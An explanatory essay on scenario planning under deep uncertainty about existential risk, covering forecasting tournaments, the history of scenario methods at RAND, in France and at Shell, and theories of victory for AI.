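# Scenario planning as a method for choosing strategies under deep uncertainty about existential risk

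## The decision problem and the basic terms

Scenario planning is a family of methods for choosing a course of action by testing it against several possible futures instead of a single forecast. Analysts at RAND, an American research institute, developed early forms of it to think about nuclear war. The oil company Shell made it well known in business, and climate planners use versions of it today. Researchers have also applied it to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, which could happen even if people survive. For example, Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that applies scenario planning to artificial intelligence, counts extinction, permanent human disempowerment and lasting dystopia as existential outcomes.

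Suppose a foundation has a fixed sum to spend on reducing the existential risk from some new technology, and has to commit most of it this year. It could pay for emergency measures that would be ready within three years, or it could train specialists and help set up an international inspectorate, which would take fifteen years to become useful. If the dangerous form of the technology arrives in five years, most of the money for the inspectorate will have achieved nothing. If it arrives in thirty, the emergency measures will probably be out of date. Nobody can establish the arrival date before the foundation has to commit the money, and waiting for better evidence would delay the inspectorate by as long as the foundation waits. A government choosing between a crash programme and a treaty faces much the same problem.

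### Strategies, scenarios and forecasts

A strategy is a course of action open to the decision-maker. A scenario is a description of a possible future, usually a combination of values for the main uncertainties ("the technology arrives early and the great powers do not cooperate"). Planners use scenarios to test strategies, not to predict the future. A forecast is an estimate of how likely a specified event is by a specified date. Forecasters want the event stated so exactly that someone who could see the future could answer without asking what the question meant. "Will at least ten governments ratify the treaty by the end of 2028?" is exact enough, but "Will the technology become dangerous?" is not.

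The table below gives invented results for the foundation, in arbitrary units of risk reduction.

| Strategy | Technology arrives early | Technology arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency measures | 10 | 2 |
| Inspectorate | 1 | 9 |
| Half the money on each | 6 | 6 |

Splitting the money does tolerably in both scenarios, though it is the best choice in neither. This makes it a robust strategy, meaning one that performs acceptably across a wide range of scenarios, even if it is the best in none. Whether the foundation should prefer it depends on the decision rule, and analysts disagree about which rule to use.

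### Risk and deep uncertainty

An insurer that covers ten thousand houses against fire does not know which will burn, but it has good records of how many burn in a year. The word "risk" often has this narrower sense in writing on decisions. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the United Nations' panel on climate change, applies it to situations with a well-founded probability distribution, and gives as an example the yearly supply of wind power in an unchanging climate. The report contrasts this with the situation that the economist Frank Knight described in 1921, in which people can list the outcomes but have only imprecise probabilities for them. (In "existential risk" the word has its everyday meaning and implies no known odds.)

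Under the definition circulated by the DMDU Society (2017), an association of researchers in this field, uncertainty is deep when the people involved in a decision do not know or do not agree on how the system works, how likely each possible future is, and how much weight each outcome deserves. The foundation's trustees could disagree on all three. One might doubt that inspectors would stop a determined state, another might put the chance of early arrival at one in ten where a colleague says one in two, and a third might care far more about extinction than about a stable dictatorship. Even if each trustee holds a definite number, the uncertainty is deep, because they have no shared evidence that would settle whose number is right. Deep uncertainty still falls short of total ignorance, because the trustees can list plausible futures and the outcomes they care about. A scenario exercise needs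 such a list to start from.

### Why forecasting is hard here

Forecasters usually start with a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a set of similar past events (a reference class). Convergence Analysis points out that the largest questions about AI have no base rate, because humanity has never gone through a transition to a world with transformative AI (AI whose effects on society would be comparable to or larger than those of the industrial revolution). The same difficulty affects any first-time catastrophe, and no forecaster could survive human extinction to record that a prediction of it was correct.

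Forecasters also improve by finding out where they were wrong, which takes decades when the question concerns 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions that resolve soon can be scored exactly but may have little to do with the catastrophe, while the questions policymakers most want answered may take decades to resolve. Skill at short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones. According to *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast?*, a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser found no good data on whether it does.

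Even over short ranges, AI forecasts have a mixed record. Convergence Analysis cites an analysis which found that forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, only narrowly beat chance in a 2019 tournament on AI progress. Mühlbacher and Scoblic, using a different set of questions, thought its forecasters had done better, but agreed that AI questions tend to be harder than most.

### The tournament of 2022

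The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, was the largest attempt to get usable estimates from informed people. The organisers recruited 169 participants, some of them specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risk, and the others "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. Participants gave probabilities for long-run catastrophes and for dozens of nearer events, then discussed them for months. They could earn money for accuracy and for rationales that persuaded others.

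The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), reported these medians for the period to 2100:

| Group | Catastrophe | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

The two groups stood furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active.

If both sides had simply been weighing evidence, months of paid argument should have narrowed a gap that large. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants were instead looking for confirmation of what they already believed, and felt freer to do so because no result would embarrass them soon. They note that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones. Some participants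 blamed the slow pace of discussion, which took place in written comments. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning.

The medians should be treated with caution for other reasons too. About 42% of the specialists, against 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about existential risk is common. Roughly half the specialists dropped out. In a related survey of the public, asking for the chance of extinction as odds ("1 in so many") instead of as a percentage lowered the answers by a factor of about a million. Asked about this, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute said that practised forecasters were probably less susceptible. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect would be far larger than the difference between 6% and 1%.

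The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025, three years after the tournament. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. A foundation therefore cannot use these track records to decide which group's estimate of extinction risk to adopt.

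### The position in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has since moved to regular surveys of a standing panel. In the May and June 2026 wave, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it asked how likely it was that an AI-related catastrophe would kill, within five years, more than 10% of the people alive. It asked separately about a world of slow AI progress, where AI is still a capable assistant in 2030, and a world of rapid progress, where AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave these answers:

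| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In these figures, the median expert's probability for 2100 is five times as high in one scenario as in the other, so the estimate depends heavily on the scenario. We cannot tell from them whether opinion has shifted since 2022, because the disputed earlier medians were for extinction from any cause, whereas the new ones are for a lesser catastrophe caused by AI alone, assuming a given rate of progress.

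It is still uncertain which of the two worlds is coming. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the same panel's forecasts, made in April and May 2026, of when artificial general intelligence will arrive. It uses a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a comparable cost. The median expert thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 25% chance of arrival after 2065. Superforecasters gave 2047. The foundation in the example would need to make different grants for arrival in 2039 than for arrival in 2065.

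Panellists who had answered nine months earlier now expected AI to matter more by 2040, and the superforecasters had shifted further than the experts. The median expert forecast was that, by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. One model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

### The case for keeping probabilities

Forecasts are still a better tool than scenarios when an event is near, sharply defined and similar to past events, as with a treaty vote next year. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue that even if useful foresight reaches only one to five years ahead, the expected number of lives saved would justify the effort, because people who revise their beliefs quickly can guide many small, timely adjustments. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger also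 argues that people making complex decisions already rely on forecasts, their own or other people's, whether or not they state them.

A generation ago, climate researchers argued over whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. The IPCC had published emissions scenarios without probabilities and used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C over the century. Stephen Schneider, and separately John Reilly and colleagues, objected that users would choose scenarios arbitrarily or treat them all as equally likely, even though some assumptions behind the highest emissions, such as fast growth in both population and income per person, seemed unlikely to occur together. Arnulf Grübler and others replied that nobody had a method for assigning probabilities to social trends a century away that would survive scientific review. According to the IPCC, Suraje Dessai and Mike Hulme took a middle position,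 arguing that any single detailed scenario has a vanishingly small probability, but that one representing a cluster of similar futures can be judged more or less likely than another.

That seems the most workable of the three positions, partly because analysts who leave out probabilities still assume them implicitly. CEVE 421/521's *Deep Uncertainty*, a set of university lecture notes on the dispute, observes that any measure of robustness added up across scenarios depends on which scenarios the analyst included, so the selection acts as a probability distribution. An analyst who writes five scenarios of early arrival and one of late arrival, and then counts the scenarios in which a strategy succeeds, has in effect treated early arrival as five times as likely as late arrival.

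Lempert (2025), by contrast, argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that under deep uncertainty, advice built on predictions can often undermine trust and lead to worse decisions. The danger is greatest when people must agree on a single figure before using it to choose a strategy. The foundation can instead start with the strategies and consider the figure afterwards.

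Let *p* be the probability that the technology arrives early. From the table of invented results, the expected value of the emergency measures is 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 8*p*. For the inspectorate it is *p* + 9(1 − *p*), or 9 − 8*p*, and for the split it is always 6. The emergency measures therefore come out ahead when *p* is above 50%, the inspectorate when *p* is below 37.5%, and the split in between. Trustees who put early arrival at 60% and at 95% disagree a great deal and can still sign the same grants. Trustees at 30% and 55% cannot, and it is their disagreement that is worth paying forecasters to reduce. (The entries in the table are open to dispute as well, so the thresholds are softer than they look.)

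### Joining the two methods

Scenario planning and forecasting complement each other because planners can use scenarios to find the questions worth forecasting, and forecasts to judge how much weight each scenario deserves. Convergence Analysis reaches the same conclusion, arguing that an ideal strategy would work in every scenario but most work only in some, so planners have to judge which scenarios are more likely.

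The best-known proposal for doing this is *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), an article by Scoblic and the psychologist Philip Tetlock. It argues that scenarios are often too broad to act on and forecasts too narrow. It proposes using question clusters, which are groups of precise short-range questions whose answers help show which long-range scenario is emerging. The article takes four scenarios that RAND had written for China in 2050, ranging from triumph to implosion. For the triumph scenario, it suggests asking, among other things, whether China would control a particular disputed island by the end of 2020 and whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. No single answer should change a government's strategy much, but if the forecasts for a whole cluster shift in the same direction, the government has reason to adjust its strategy before the events occur.

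The proposal depends on the choice of questions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock want indicators that correlate strongly with the long-run outcome and weakly with one another, but concede that the simplest clusters rely on informed observers' hunches about which indicators qualify. The 2022 tournament gives some reason for concern, because the participants most and least worried about AI agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-run indicators. If two camps expect the same events over the next few years, observing those events cannot show which camp is right about the risk over the century.

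In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. One group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the other put it at 0.12%. The participants searched for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates. Such questions are harder to find than plausible warning signs, but they are the kind a cluster needs.

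*Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman, 2026), a joint publication of RAND and Metaculus, turns the proposal into a working procedure. Analysts write scenarios as usual and break them down into drivers and observable signals. They rewrite the signals as questions with checkable answers and prioritize those whose answers would be most useful for the decision. They revise the scenarios as the forecasts change, and re-examine their assumptions when a question resolves unexpectedly.

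### The steps of a scenario exercise

There is no standard procedure. Convergence Analysis' *AI Clarity*, a research agenda, divides the work into two activities, exploring scenarios and evaluating strategies across them. In more detail, an exercise on existential risk can run as follows:

1. Define success, by describing the catastrophes to avoid and the secure state to aim for.
2. Choose the main uncertainties and combine their possible values into a manageable set of scenarios.
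3. Play the scenarios out, in written narratives or in tabletop exercises where people take the parts of governments, companies and other actors.
4. Compare the available strategies across the scenarios.
5. Test the promising strategies by simulation, running them through many more futures to find the conditions under which they fail.
6. Plan changes of course, by deciding which indicators to watch and what reading of each should set off a prepared action.

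## How scenario planning developed at RAND, in France and at Shell

Planners had worked out several of these steps by the mid-1970s, long before anyone applied them to existential risk in general, though the earliest work concerned a war that could have killed much of humanity.

### Herman Kahn and nuclear war

After the Second World War, the US Department of Defense had to decide which new weapons to fund, and each took years to develop. When officials approved a weapon, they could not know whether it would work, what the political situation would be once it was ready, or what rival countries would have built in the meantime (Bradfield, 2012, *Scenario success criteria*). RAND, which then worked for the Air Force, responded with the Delphi technique, which pools the opinions of many experts, and with systems analysis, in which analysts modelled future conditions and tested policies against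 them. Scenarios grew out of systems analysis, decades before RAND developed its computer-based methods for deep uncertainty.

Herman Kahn, RAND's leading authority on civil defence in the 1950s, thought that military planning rested on wishful thinking. He wrote scenarios of an accidental nuclear war to show how badly the existing doctrine could turn out. According to *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014), Kahn laid out several paths to a war with the Soviet Union so that the Air Force could see how different sequences of events led to desirable or undesirable outcomes. He insisted that the scenarios were hypothetical and attached no probabilities to them.

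By Bradfield's account, Kahn was looking for alternatives to mass annihilation. If every nuclear war ended in the same way, there would be no reason to compare ways of limiting one or of protecting civilians. Still, it sounds perverse to call any outcome of a nuclear war desirable, and the best-known objection to Kahn is that his scenarios made such a war seem winnable. The worry is that leaders who have studied wars they could survive will be readier to risk one. Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* reports that his detractors saw him as a cynical cold warrior. It acknowledges that a quick reading of his *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) explains why, because the book is not mainly about preventing war.

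Both sides could be right. Nuclear wars could differ enormously in how many people they killed, and officials who understood this might take more risks. Scenarios about existential risk pose the same problem. A scenario in which humanity recovers from a catastrophe helps a planner compare food reserves with shelters, but it may also make the catastrophe look tolerable.

Kahn left RAND in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute, where he turned to public policy. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener defined scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that draw attention to causes and points of decision. Such a scenario shows how a situation could come about, step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. Suppose a faulty radar reports missiles, a commander sends up bombers as a precaution, and the other side takes the bombers for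 an attack. A planner who writes out this sequence may notice that a rule about when bombers can take off would help more than a better bomber. The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* gives another purpose, to reduce "carry-over" thinking, where people picture the year 2000 as much like 1965 even though they know it cannot be.

### La Prospective

In the 1950s, while Kahn was still at RAND, the French philosopher Gaston Berger founded a centre to study France's long-term political and social future. He named his approach La Prospective. Bradfield traces it to the repeated failure of conventional forecasting in France, but Berger was also motivated by his belief that people could create the future. Planners of his school described a future they wanted in a "normative" scenario and used that to guide policy. Pierre Massé, who directed national economic planning, brought the approach into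 France's fourth national plan in the early 1960s. Bertrand de Jouvenel, who joined the centre in 1966, used scenarios to describe "scientific utopias" and then proposed ways to bring them about.

Kahn's scenarios start from the present and follow events forwards. A planner can instead start from a desired future and work backwards, asking what would have to happen first. This suits a government, which controls many of the means of reaching that future, better than it suits a small foundation. It also requires some agreement on what to aim for, which people may not have under deep uncertainty.

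### Three schools

Bradfield, Wright and colleagues (2005), in *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning*, sorted the many methods that followed into three main schools. In a later thesis, Bradfield calls them Intuitive Logics, Probabilistic Modified Trends and La Prospective.

Shell and two American consultancies developed Intuitive Logics from Kahn's work. Its practitioners write a few coherent accounts of the future, relying mainly on judgement. Practitioners of Probabilistic Modified Trends start from historical data. In trend-impact analysis, they extend a past trend, list unprecedented events that could disturb it, and ask experts how likely each event is and how far it would shift the trend. Cross-impact analysis, which Gordon and Helmer developed at RAND in 1966, also accounts for how one event changes the probability of another. For example,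 experts might put the chance of an oil embargo at 10% in general but 50% if a war breaks out. La Prospective became more mathematical in the 1970s, when Michel Godet added computer programs that identify the key variables and estimate the probabilities of scenarios.

*Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), a history of scenario planning at Shell by two former employees, describes the American approach as concerned with probability and the French approach as concerned with what should happen. Its description of the American approach fits Gordon and Helmer better than Kahn. Shell's planners knew both approaches but didn't follow either, and required above all that a scenario be plausible.

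### The first attempts at Shell

Shell turned to scenarios because its managers had lost confidence in its forecasts. In 1965 the company introduced a computer-driven planning system that looked six years ahead. Wack (1985) recalled in *Scenarios* that the system assumed a world of "more of the same". Six years was too short for an oil company because new projects have long lead times. In the same year, Shell gave Ted Newland, a company veteran, a vague instruction to think about the future. Studies of the year 2000 and of 1985 then suggested that the industry could not keep expanding as it had, and that power in the oil market would shift from buyers to sellers.

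Pierre Wack, then a planner at Shell's French company, knew Kahn's work and wanted to try it on a business problem. According to Davis, in *How does Shell do scenarios*, Wack also counted La Prospective among his influences. For the French trial he chose two uncertainties: whether natural gas, the only fuel that could compete with oil, would be plentiful or scarce, and whether the French government would keep its rules favouring national oil companies or relax them to meet European policy. Combining the possible outcomes gave four scenarios.

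Wack was disappointed by his grid of scenarios for Shell in France, which combined scarce or plentiful gas with a liberalised market or the old rules. Each scenario suggested an obvious strategy, and the strategies conflicted. Shell would presumably want to expand in France if gas was scarce and the market was liberalised, but not if gas was plentiful and the old rules remained. The managers could have worked that out unaided, and they still had no reason to prepare for one case over the other. Consultants later made this kind of two-by-two grid the standard technique, which *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) credits to Wack. Wilkinson and Kupers say that such grids were never central to Shell's practice, which fits Wack's low opinion of his own.

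In 1971 the planners tried again, this time for the whole group of companies, with these four scenarios:

| Scenario | Main assumption |
|---|---|
| I | No surprises: the future that the existing planning system already assumed |
| II | Producer governments triple their tax income from each barrel, and economic growth and oil demand suffer |
| III | The world economy grows half as fast as in Scenario I, and weak demand limits the price of oil |
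| IV | Coal and nuclear power take some of oil's market |

The four scenarios covered a wide range of futures, and each was internally consistent, but Shell's top managers could not use them. Wack says that many companies reach this point, where managers ask "So what!" and planners give up, often deciding that managers cannot cope with uncertainty. He disagreed, because the same managers regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on drilling for oil that might not exist. For those decisions, they could reason from geological theory and compare the site with similar formations elsewhere. The scenarios gave them nothing comparable. A manager could read that growth might halve, but he did not learn enough about the causes to form his own view.

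### Predetermined elements

Wack's remedy was to separate what was really uncertain from what only looked uncertain. He called an event a "predetermined element" if it had already happened, or almost certainly would, but its consequences had yet to appear. His example is heavy monsoon rain on the upper basin of the Ganges. Something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days, at Allahabad three or four days later, and at Benares two days after that. This forecast is safe because the rain has already fallen and people know how the river carries it. Wack warned that there are seldom enough predetermined elements for a single forecast of everything that matters, so planners still need scenarios for the rest.

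To find the predetermined elements in the oil market, Wack's team studied what each producing country would want. They expected the industry in Iran to find more oil than it pumped for about five years, after which production would overtake discovery. They followed the ratio of reserves to yearly production, which gives the number of years the oil would last at that rate. Iran's ratio fell quickly under all four of the 1971 scenarios. A government in that position gains by selling its oil more slowly and at a higher price. The team therefore concluded that Iran would stop trying to expand production, try to raise prices, and perhaps cut output. They saw no hostility to the West in this, and Wack wrote that "if we were Iranian, we would behave the same way."

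Saudi Arabia had far more oil but fewer ways to spend the income. The oil companies' plans required it to produce 20 million barrels a day by 1985, which would have earned more than its government could use. Inflation would erode any surplus it banked, so it had a reason to leave oil in the ground, where it would keep its value. The team sorted the exporters by the size of their reserves and by their capacity to spend oil income productively, and found no country with plenty of both. So no government that had the oil had a reason to pump as much as the importers were counting on. Japan's demand was growing by about 20% a year, and American gas production had levelled off. The planners thought that only something close to a lasting world depression would keep the market slack enough to prevent a large rise in prices.

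### From understanding to decisions

In September 1972 the team presented six new scenarios in two families. The three scenarios in the A family included an oil shortage in 1975, when the producers were due to renegotiate their price agreement. In one, private companies dealt with the shortage; in another, governments stepped in; and in the third, nobody found a solution and an energy crisis followed.

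In the B family of scenarios, there was enough oil. Most managers believed this. The planners did not, and they wanted to show the managers what would have to happen for it to be true. One version required about ten years of low economic growth, which governments and voters would have resisted. Another required three "miracles": huge discoveries in every oil region at once, producers willing to run down their reserves for the importers' benefit, and no war or accident that called for spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of large enough discoveries at 30% in each region. If there were five regions and the results were independent, the chance of success in all five would be 0.3⁵, or about one in 400. In the third version, the world muddled through. The planners could not justify this version, but kept it as a check on strategies designed for the A family.

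The discovery argument depends on probabilities, and Wack also calls the A family the more likely outcome. Shell's planners avoided numerical probabilities for whole scenarios, but they still judged how likely outcomes were, and could hardly have challenged their managers' optimism otherwise.

Wack distinguished "first-generation" scenarios from "decision scenarios". Planners write first-generation scenarios by giving different values to an obvious uncertainty, such as an oil price of $20 or $40. They build decision scenarios on an analysis of causes, and use them to change what managers assume about how the world works. Wack thought first-generation scenarios were still worth writing, because planners learn from them which outcomes are impossible and which are already on the way.

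The 1972 presentation persuaded Shell's top managers to extend scenario planning to the larger operating companies and to warn the governments of the main oil-consuming countries. But over the following months, Wack found that at most a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. In 1973 the planners therefore treated the disruption as certain and dropped the B family. They still did not know when the disruption would come, how far prices would rise or how governments and companies would react.

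The team added two "phantom" scenarios for managers who still wanted to build refineries and order tankers. In these, the disruption came five or fifteen years late, the typical times needed to bring a new oil facility into service and to pay it off, respectively. Shell could then estimate its regret, meaning what it would lose by preparing for a shock that came late. The team told the exploration business that it was about to lose most of its concessions, and the refining and marketing business that it was about to become a low-growth industry. In October 1973 war broke out between Israel and its neighbours, Arab producers cut their output, and the price of oil quadrupled.

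### Did Shell foresee the oil shock?

Shell's Jeremy Bentham told the science site EarthSky that scenarios had helped the company understand the oil price problems of the 1970s in advance. Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* makes much the same claim in its title. Bradfield reports a belief that scenarios helped Shell rise from one of the smaller major oil companies to the second largest. He also cites surveys which found that the number of large American firms using scenarios doubled in the two years after the crisis. The crisis itself had given these firms a reason to use scenarios, regardless of what they believed about Shell.

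Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, gives a less flattering account. He joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974, just after the shock, and worked in the scenario team for over five years. The prices below come from his article, the first two from Shell's own documents and the third from his memory:

| Estimate | Price per barrel |
|---|---|
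| Shell study, January 1971 | No more than $2.75 by 1975 and $3.50 by 1985 |
| Highest of the scenarios in Shell's book of January 1973 | $6.15 |
| Jefferson's own guess, given to Shell's chairman | $10 to $12 after 1976 |

Jefferson says the actual rise matched his guess. Shell's planners had changed their views considerably in two years, but even their "Energy Crisis" scenario assumed a much smaller rise than the one that occurred.

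The historian Nuno Luis Madureira, who worked for neither side, comes to a similar conclusion in *The Energy Crises of the 1970s* (Bösch and Graf, 2014). He thinks Wack and Newland came closer than almost anyone else, but says they expected an oil price of about $5 by 1975 and $7 or $8 by 1985, and had no clear idea when the rise would come. Because they underestimated the rise, he argues, they also missed the recession and inflation that followed. Wack, however, writes that simulations of a shock at different points in the business cycle led Shell to prepare for an unusually serious downturn. Jefferson found the company's growth and inflation estimates too optimistic when he arrived. Perhaps Shell prepared for a worse downturn than other firms expected, but not for one as bad as the one that came.

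Neither Wack's account nor Jefferson's supports the popular claim that Shell predicted the oil shock of October 1973. Wack never claimed to have known the date or size of the price rise. His account supports a narrower claim, that by late 1972 his team had identified the cause of a coming shortage and the direction in which prices would move. The January 1973 book also supports this, and Jefferson confirms that its three "A" scenarios contained a break in the price and availability of oil before 1980.

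Wack and Jefferson differ over what the team said that year. Wack places the image of the rapids in scenarios he wrote before the embargo, whereas Jefferson traces the term to a scenario book of October 1974. Even if Wack misdated the image, Shell's planners did give a warning before the war. Jefferson describes a paper of May 1973 in which they set out a single scenario of danger to the industrialised world from the oil market and urged governments to attend to it.

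That paper is odd evidence for scenario planning, since by then the planners were concentrating on one future and had come close to making a forecast. James Akins, who directed fuels and energy at the US State Department, reached a similar view without scenarios, using recent history and his knowledge of Middle Eastern governments, and published it in April 1973. Both he and the Shell team asked what the oil producers would want to do, whereas most Western analysts, in Madureira's account, had assumed that producers would not risk their income by cutting output. The episode is therefore better evidence for studying the interests of the main actors than for writing several scenarios.

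Neither Wack nor Jefferson is a neutral source, since Wack was describing his own achievement and Jefferson believes that Wack took too much credit from his colleagues. Jefferson's memory of having guessed the price correctly is also weaker evidence than his quotations from dated documents. Shell had its own interests too. Andersson argues in *Ghost in a Shell* that the company used scenarios to answer the claim that oil was a limited resource, made by OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, and by the Club of Rome, a group that warned of limits to growth.

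### The investment in nuclear power

The scenario work also contributed to at least one expensive mistake. In its scenario book of January 1971, Shell suggested that higher oil prices would bring other fuels into use, especially coal but also nuclear power. In 1973 the company bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a design for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor. It gave up the stake in 1981, after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices. Shell might have invested in nuclear power without the scenarios, but Jimmy Davidson, its former head of planning, recalled that Newland's work had led directly to investments in coal and nuclear power.

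Shell was right that oil would become expensive but still lost money on its nuclear investment, because high oil prices did not make reactors quick or cheap to build. Jefferson says some people saw clear warnings about construction times as early as 1971. Slow reactor construction was close to what Wack called a predetermined element, and his 1973 scenarios assumed that no alternative fuel could be ready before the 1980s. By 1978 Shell's planners had concluded that long lead times ruled out any significant advance in nuclear power. But Jefferson credits the scenario team with talking the company out of unwise expansion in refining and chemicals. That may have been worth more than the nuclear stake cost, but he gives no figures.

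### Working lessons

Wack drew his main lesson from the two-thirds of Shell that had not acted. He thought each manager has a picture of how the world works and considers only the options that fit it. A manager who believes demand for oil always recovers will read a low-growth scenario as a bad year or two and keep ordering tankers. To change his mind, planners have to show him why producers would hold oil back, in terms he can check against his own experience.

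The scenario must also bear on something the manager already worries about. Wilkinson and Kupers quote Wack, who compared this to feeding a goldfish, where the bread has to be close enough for the fish to reach. They report that Shell's top managers largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s, even though they were plausible and challenging. A later head of the team spent his first six months interviewing more than 100 executives for three or four hours each.

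The foundation in the earlier example has the same difficulty as Shell's managers in 1971. Its two scenarios, early and late arrival, only vary an obvious quantity. They help the trustees work out which grant is best at each probability, but not settle on a probability or think of a better grant. For that, the trustees would have to ask what could make the technology arrive early, who would gain from hurrying it, and what is already fixed. Suppose they found that only two laboratories had the necessary equipment and that a third would take eight years to build. An early arrival would then depend on those two laboratories, and the trustees might do more good by funding an agreement between their owners than by funding emergency measures or an inspectorate.

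Trustees will often find it harder than Shell did to identify predetermined elements. Wack's team could start from estimated reserves, known construction times and governments' long records of behaviour, but planners who study an unprecedented catastrophe may have few facts as firm. They may also be tempted to treat a strong hunch as a predetermined element. Jefferson says that Wack and Newland later took seriously a scenario of renewed peace and prosperity, and paid too little attention to the danger of further upheaval in the Middle East before the Iranian revolution. A planner who calls something predetermined should be able to name the past event behind it and explain, step by step, how its consequences follow.

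## Defining success: threat models and theories of victory

The foundation scored every strategy in its table of results by how much it reduced risk, as if the trustees had already agreed which risks to reduce. If one trustee mainly fears terrorists and another mainly fears a tyrannical government, they will score the inspectorate differently, and better forecasts won't settle their disagreement. Participants therefore begin an exercise by setting the standard for judging strategies.

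Planners can define success as avoiding the paths to catastrophe described in threat models. They can also define it using a theory of victory, which describes a secure end state and a plausible way to reach it.

### Threat models

Kahn's sequence of the faulty radar, the cautious commander and the misread bombers is a threat model. Planners can score a strategy by how many steps it would block and how reliably. For AI, Convergence Analysis gives loss of control and catastrophic misuse as examples of threat models.

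This works well for people with narrow jobs. A laboratory safety officer needs to know how a virus could get out, but doesn't need to know what the world should look like in 2200. It works less well for someone choosing a general strategy. It is often unclear which paths end in an existential catastrophe and which end in an ordinary one, and planners cannot ignore the ordinary ones, because a large accident might weaken governments just before a worse danger arrives, or frighten them into acting in time.

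Blocking one path to catastrophe can open another. If the foundation's inspectors publish what they find so that engineers can avoid accidents, they also show terrorists how the technology works. No list of threat models is complete, so a strategy that blocks every listed path may still fail.

### A term from military strategy

The French planners of La Prospective already worked backwards from a future they wanted, but the phrase "theory of victory" comes from military writing. Colin Gray used it in *Nuclear Strategy* (1979), an article he wrote at Kahn's Hudson Institute. American policy was to deter a Soviet attack by threatening assured destruction. Gray objected that if deterrence failed, the president could only surrender or fight on without a clear strategy. He asked how planners could choose weapons and targets without knowing how the war should end.

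Gray and Keith Payne followed this in 1980 with the essay "Victory is Possible". According to Arms Control Wonk's *What's the Objective in a Nuclear War?*, the Nixon administration had settled for "sufficiency" instead of victory, and the Reagan administration revived the aim of victory. Critics objected, as they had to Kahn, that nobody wins a nuclear war. President Kennedy had said in 1962 that the fruits of victory in a worldwide nuclear war would be ashes.

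In *On Theories of Victory, Red and Blue*, a study of possible wars with Russia and China, Roberts (2020) describes a theory of victory as an explanation of why a strategy's means would bring about its ends. American war colleges teach strategy as the matching of ends, ways and means, but a government can list all three without giving that explanation. Planners have to write the theory down before anyone can test it in a wargame. The foundation might list an end (no dangerous version of the technology), a way (inspection) and a means (trained specialists) without explaining why a determined state would let the inspectors in.

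Some strategists, including Frank Hoffman, whom Roberts quotes, prefer the term "theory of success" for national strategy because its aim is rarely to defeat an adversary. Roberts keeps "victory" because he thinks Russian and Chinese leaders see their conflict with the United States as zero-sum. "Success" would then suit existential risk better, since an asteroid is not an adversary and even rival governments share an interest in avoiding extinction. Writers on AI have nonetheless mostly kept the term "victory".

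Roberts' answer to another objection applies more easily to existential risk, where most of the problem is making success last. Critics argue that victory is a poor guide to action because a country can win a war and still fail to secure the peace. Roberts replies that a theory of victory must therefore cover the conditions for a durable peace as well as the enemy's defeat.

### Early lists for AI

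Hobbhahn, Räuker and colleagues (2022), in *What success looks like*, sketched six ways in which the arrival of transformative AI could go well. They used "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to pursue the goals its operators intend. They had doubts about every route:

| Route to success | Main doubt |
|---|---|
| Alignment turns out to be easy | The supporting analogies, such as parents' care for their children, are weak |
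| Many technical safeguards and regulations work together | Safeguards may not keep up with more intelligent systems |
| An accident leads to strict regulation | AI is very useful and hard to define in law, so joint regulation is unlikely |
| The first transformative AI is well aligned by luck | Someone must still stop everyone else from deploying an unaligned one |
| The United States and China lead global cooperation | Every relevant power has to take part and restrain the others |
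| One state project gains a large lead | Such a lead is hard to gain or recognise, and the leader may misuse it |

Räuker and Aird later sorted theories of victory for AI into five categories, which largely overlap with these six.

### Criteria for a theory of victory

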